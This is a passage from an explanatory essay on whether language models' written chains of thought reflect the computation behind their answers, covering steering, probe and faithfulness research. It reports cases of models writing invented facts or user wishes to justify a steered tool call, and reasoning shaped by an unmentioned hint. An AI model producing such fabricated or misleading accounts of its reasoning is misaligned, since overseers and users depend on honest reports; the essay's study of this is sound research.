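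When steering changed the model's decision, its written reasoning often changed to support the new one. A user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music, but when steered towards tool use, it wrote reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100. On one set of questions, steering made Qwen use a tool in 62 cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. Two other language models classified these cases. Their classifications matched in 58, and in 53 both labelled Qwen's reasoning as containing invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported its choice. People did something similar when they explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected.

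The steering doesn't establish that the decision was final before the text began, because the researchers calculated *v* from activations at that point but kept adding it while the model wrote. They also found that Qwen was easier to steer when it wrote out its reasoning. The same push towards tool use changed 62 per cent of decisions with written reasoning and 29 per cent without. This suggests that the text affects the decision, perhaps by carrying forward the effect of the steering, though a model that writes more also receives the push more times.

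### Easy questions and hard ones

How long a model goes on writing after it has settled on an answer depends heavily on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to identify the model's eventual answer in three ways:

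- A probe predicted it from the activations.
- They cut the text off and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model read the text so far and judged which answer, if any, the writer had committed to.

The easier questions, from a test called MMLU-Redux, mostly require recall. The probe and the forced answers were accurate on these almost from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. The harder questions, from GPQA-Diamond, require graduate-level science and several steps. All three methods were close to guessing on these at first and improved together.

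Boppana and colleagues summarised the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the text went on. A score near zero means they rose at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text followed its internal state less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did, even on the hard questions.

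Much of the chain of thought on easy questions made no difference to the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent could save 68 per cent of the tokens while keeping 97 per cent of the model's performance.

They call such writing "performative", which suggests more pretence than they have shown. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90 per cent before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. That looks like pretence, but on a question about the programming language Python, the probe had also reached 90 per cent when the model wrote that the rules differ between versions 2 and 3, and both the text and the probe then moved to a different answer. A student who is nearly sure of an answer may likewise have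 good reason to check the other options, and can tell only afterwards that the check was unnecessary.

The researchers also looked at places where the model backtracked, reconsidered or seemed to have a sudden insight. In 215 of 522 chains on easy questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These turns occurred about 2 times per 100 steps in those chains and 4.5 times in the rest. The difference is real, but much smaller than the paper's abstract implies when it says the turns occur "almost exclusively" where the model's internal state shifts a lot.

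Nobody yet knows in general whether writing "wait" reflects a change of answer or helps cause it, and the order of the two is unclear. In DeepSeek-R1, written reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe on easy questions but not on hard ones. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shift. The pattern also depended on how long a stretch of text the researchers counted over.

### When the model has to write it down

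The best argument that the written chain of thought is real reasoning comes from tasks too long for a single pass through the network. A pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. In the standard design, a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token.

Suppose a model has to track a bank balance through 200 payments and writes the new balance after each one. If an experimenter changes a written balance from 340 to 430 and the model continues from there, the final figure will be 90 too high. The model's later steps depend on what is written, much as a person's do in long division on paper.

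A model can work through a short chain of reasoning without writing it out. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing the intermediate step. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin ran alongside the two-step one. The harder questions in *Reasoning Theater* may need longer chains than a model can complete without writing.

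Wang accepts that in some systems the answer has to depend on the written text, because the model writes out formulas and a separate program calculates the answer from them. He also cites a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, which found that reading a model's chain of thought works better for catching harmful behaviour when that behaviour requires step-by-step work.

However, a model that needs many steps does not always need to write them in words. Some experimental models feed their activations straight back into the network, and Wang reports that they can beat written reasoning on tasks that involve backtracking. The argument from long tasks therefore supports treating the text as real reasoning only in models that have no other way to carry a result forward.

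Part of the evidence that a chain of thought helps simply by adding computation comes from Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who showed in 2024 that meaningless filler tokens can preserve much of its benefit on some tasks. The content of the text evidently doesn't matter in those tasks. But filler is weak evidence for *serial* computation. A row of dots gives the network more positions to compute in parallel, and because the dots are always the same, they can't pass a result back to the first layer.

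Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that each mathematics problem has its own best length of reasoning, beyond which DeepSeek-R1 becomes less accurate. The model often returned to versions of the problem it had already explored. This counts against the idea that only the amount of computation matters. However, early mistakes may partly explain the long chains, since a model that has gone wrong may write more.

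### Latent computation as the default

Wang concludes that researchers should assume by default that a model reasons through latent computation rather than in the text it writes. He argues that this best explains why models can settle on an answer before they write it, why targeted changes to activations alter the reasoning, and why written accounts are so often unreliable. But he thinks the text better explains tasks in which the answer has to go through an explicit plan, formula or tool call, and the amount of computation better explains tasks that depend on searching through many possibilities.

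His own experiments compared methods of each type on three models, with the same computing budget for each method. Latent methods led by 1.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems, text-based methods led by 2.3 points on questions that required facts from several documents, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. No method clearly led on programming. He also damaged the text while preserving the relevant activations, and then did the reverse. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher on the school problems when the activations were preserved, and 1.9 points higher on the document questions when the text was preserved.

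The leads are small, and much of the result for documents comes from the design, since Wang arranged that task so that the answer had to depend on a written plan. The experiments are better at showing where each answer applies than which applies most often. The right default also depends on what counts as an ordinary task. Latent computation is a sensible starting point for someone who mostly gives models one-line questions, but exceptions could easily outnumber the rule for someone who has models work for hours and consult their own notes.

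### True, incomplete or misleading

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* when it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Much of the dispute over faithfulness concerns omissions. For example, a hint in the prompt may influence a model's answer, but the chain of thought never mentions it. Critics treat this omission as evidence that the chain of thought is unfaithful.

The philosopher David Chalmers observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that chains of thought are often unfaithful, meaning they give inaccurate accounts of what happened inside the model, and that they are also likely to be highly incomplete. A defender of the text can argue that an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. No readable text could list every influence on a model's answer, just as the person who chose a home couldn't mention that she favoured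 the one on the right, because she didn't know it.

The defence fails when the omitted influence determined the steps. In the cosine problem, the suggested answer of 4 determined what the model wrote at each stage, so a reader who thought the steps produced the answer would have the explanation backwards. Varying the hint, as Lindsey and colleagues did, distinguishes this case from a harmless omission. The text is misleading if the written steps change to fit the unmentioned hint, and merely incomplete if they stay the same.

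Boppana and colleagues suggest that omissions are common because training mostly rewards reasoning models for reaching correct answers. This tends to keep the text relevant and free of blatant falsehoods, but it gives the models little reason to be brief or to say early which answer they have settled on.

Chalmers is also interested in the text because he wants to know a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Finding which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to identify these attitudes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a belief, a goal or something the system is only supposing. Chalmers uses these terms broadly enough that a thermostat has a goal, so he doesn't have to settle whether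 models have minds.

Feature-finding methods identify concepts better than whole propositions, and probes work for belief-like states but not obviously for goals. A chain of thought is "pre-interpreted" because it comes in sentences, and it sometimes states goals and probabilities outright. At best, it could serve as what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. But it is unfaithful and incomplete, and it would cover only systems that actually reason this way. A chain added to another system would play no part in its reasoning, so there would be even less reason to expect it to be accurate.

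On this view, a written chain of thought can be valuable without being the model's reasoning. Similarly, a diary can be good evidence of what its writer believed and wanted, even though it is not the process by which she made up her mind. The evidence is better if someone can check it against other records.

### The four tests applied to a model

The tests for a person's real reasoning give different verdicts on different pieces of a model's writing.

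| Process | Difference | Timing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two parallel paths for 36 + 59 | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| The schoolbook account of the same sum | No | No | It may affect the rest of the conversation |
| Written steps on an easy recall question | Often no | Often too late, as the answer is already settled | Unclear |
| Written balances in a long calculation | Yes, if later steps use them | Yes | Any later step can draw on them |

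The parallel paths work in a surprisingly wide range of contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was in effect adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

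Endorsement is much harder to apply to a model. A researcher can ask a model whether it stands by a reason, but the reply is more text, and the researcher must then find out what produced it. People's endorsements matter partly because someone who discovers a bias and rejects it may try to act differently. A model's endorsement would deserve similar weight if rejecting an influence in writing reliably reduced that influence later.

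### An analogy with multiple drafts

Parallel paths, early commitments and explanations produced on request all resemble features of the multiple-drafts model. Cutting off a chain of thought and demanding an answer is rather like a probe in Dennett's sense, because the answer depends on when the chain is cut off. But this is only an analogy, and Dennett and Kinsbourne devised their model to explain human consciousness.

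Unlike the brain's drafts, a language model's chain of thought is a definite record. Its tokens appear in a fixed order, and the model takes all the earlier tokens as input at every later step. The model can write that an earlier line was wrong, but that line usually stays in the text and continues to affect what follows.

Researchers can also change one word at any point in that record and let the model continue from there, as often as they like. They can't do the same with the driver, because they would have to return her to the moment before she braked and remove the child from the kerb.
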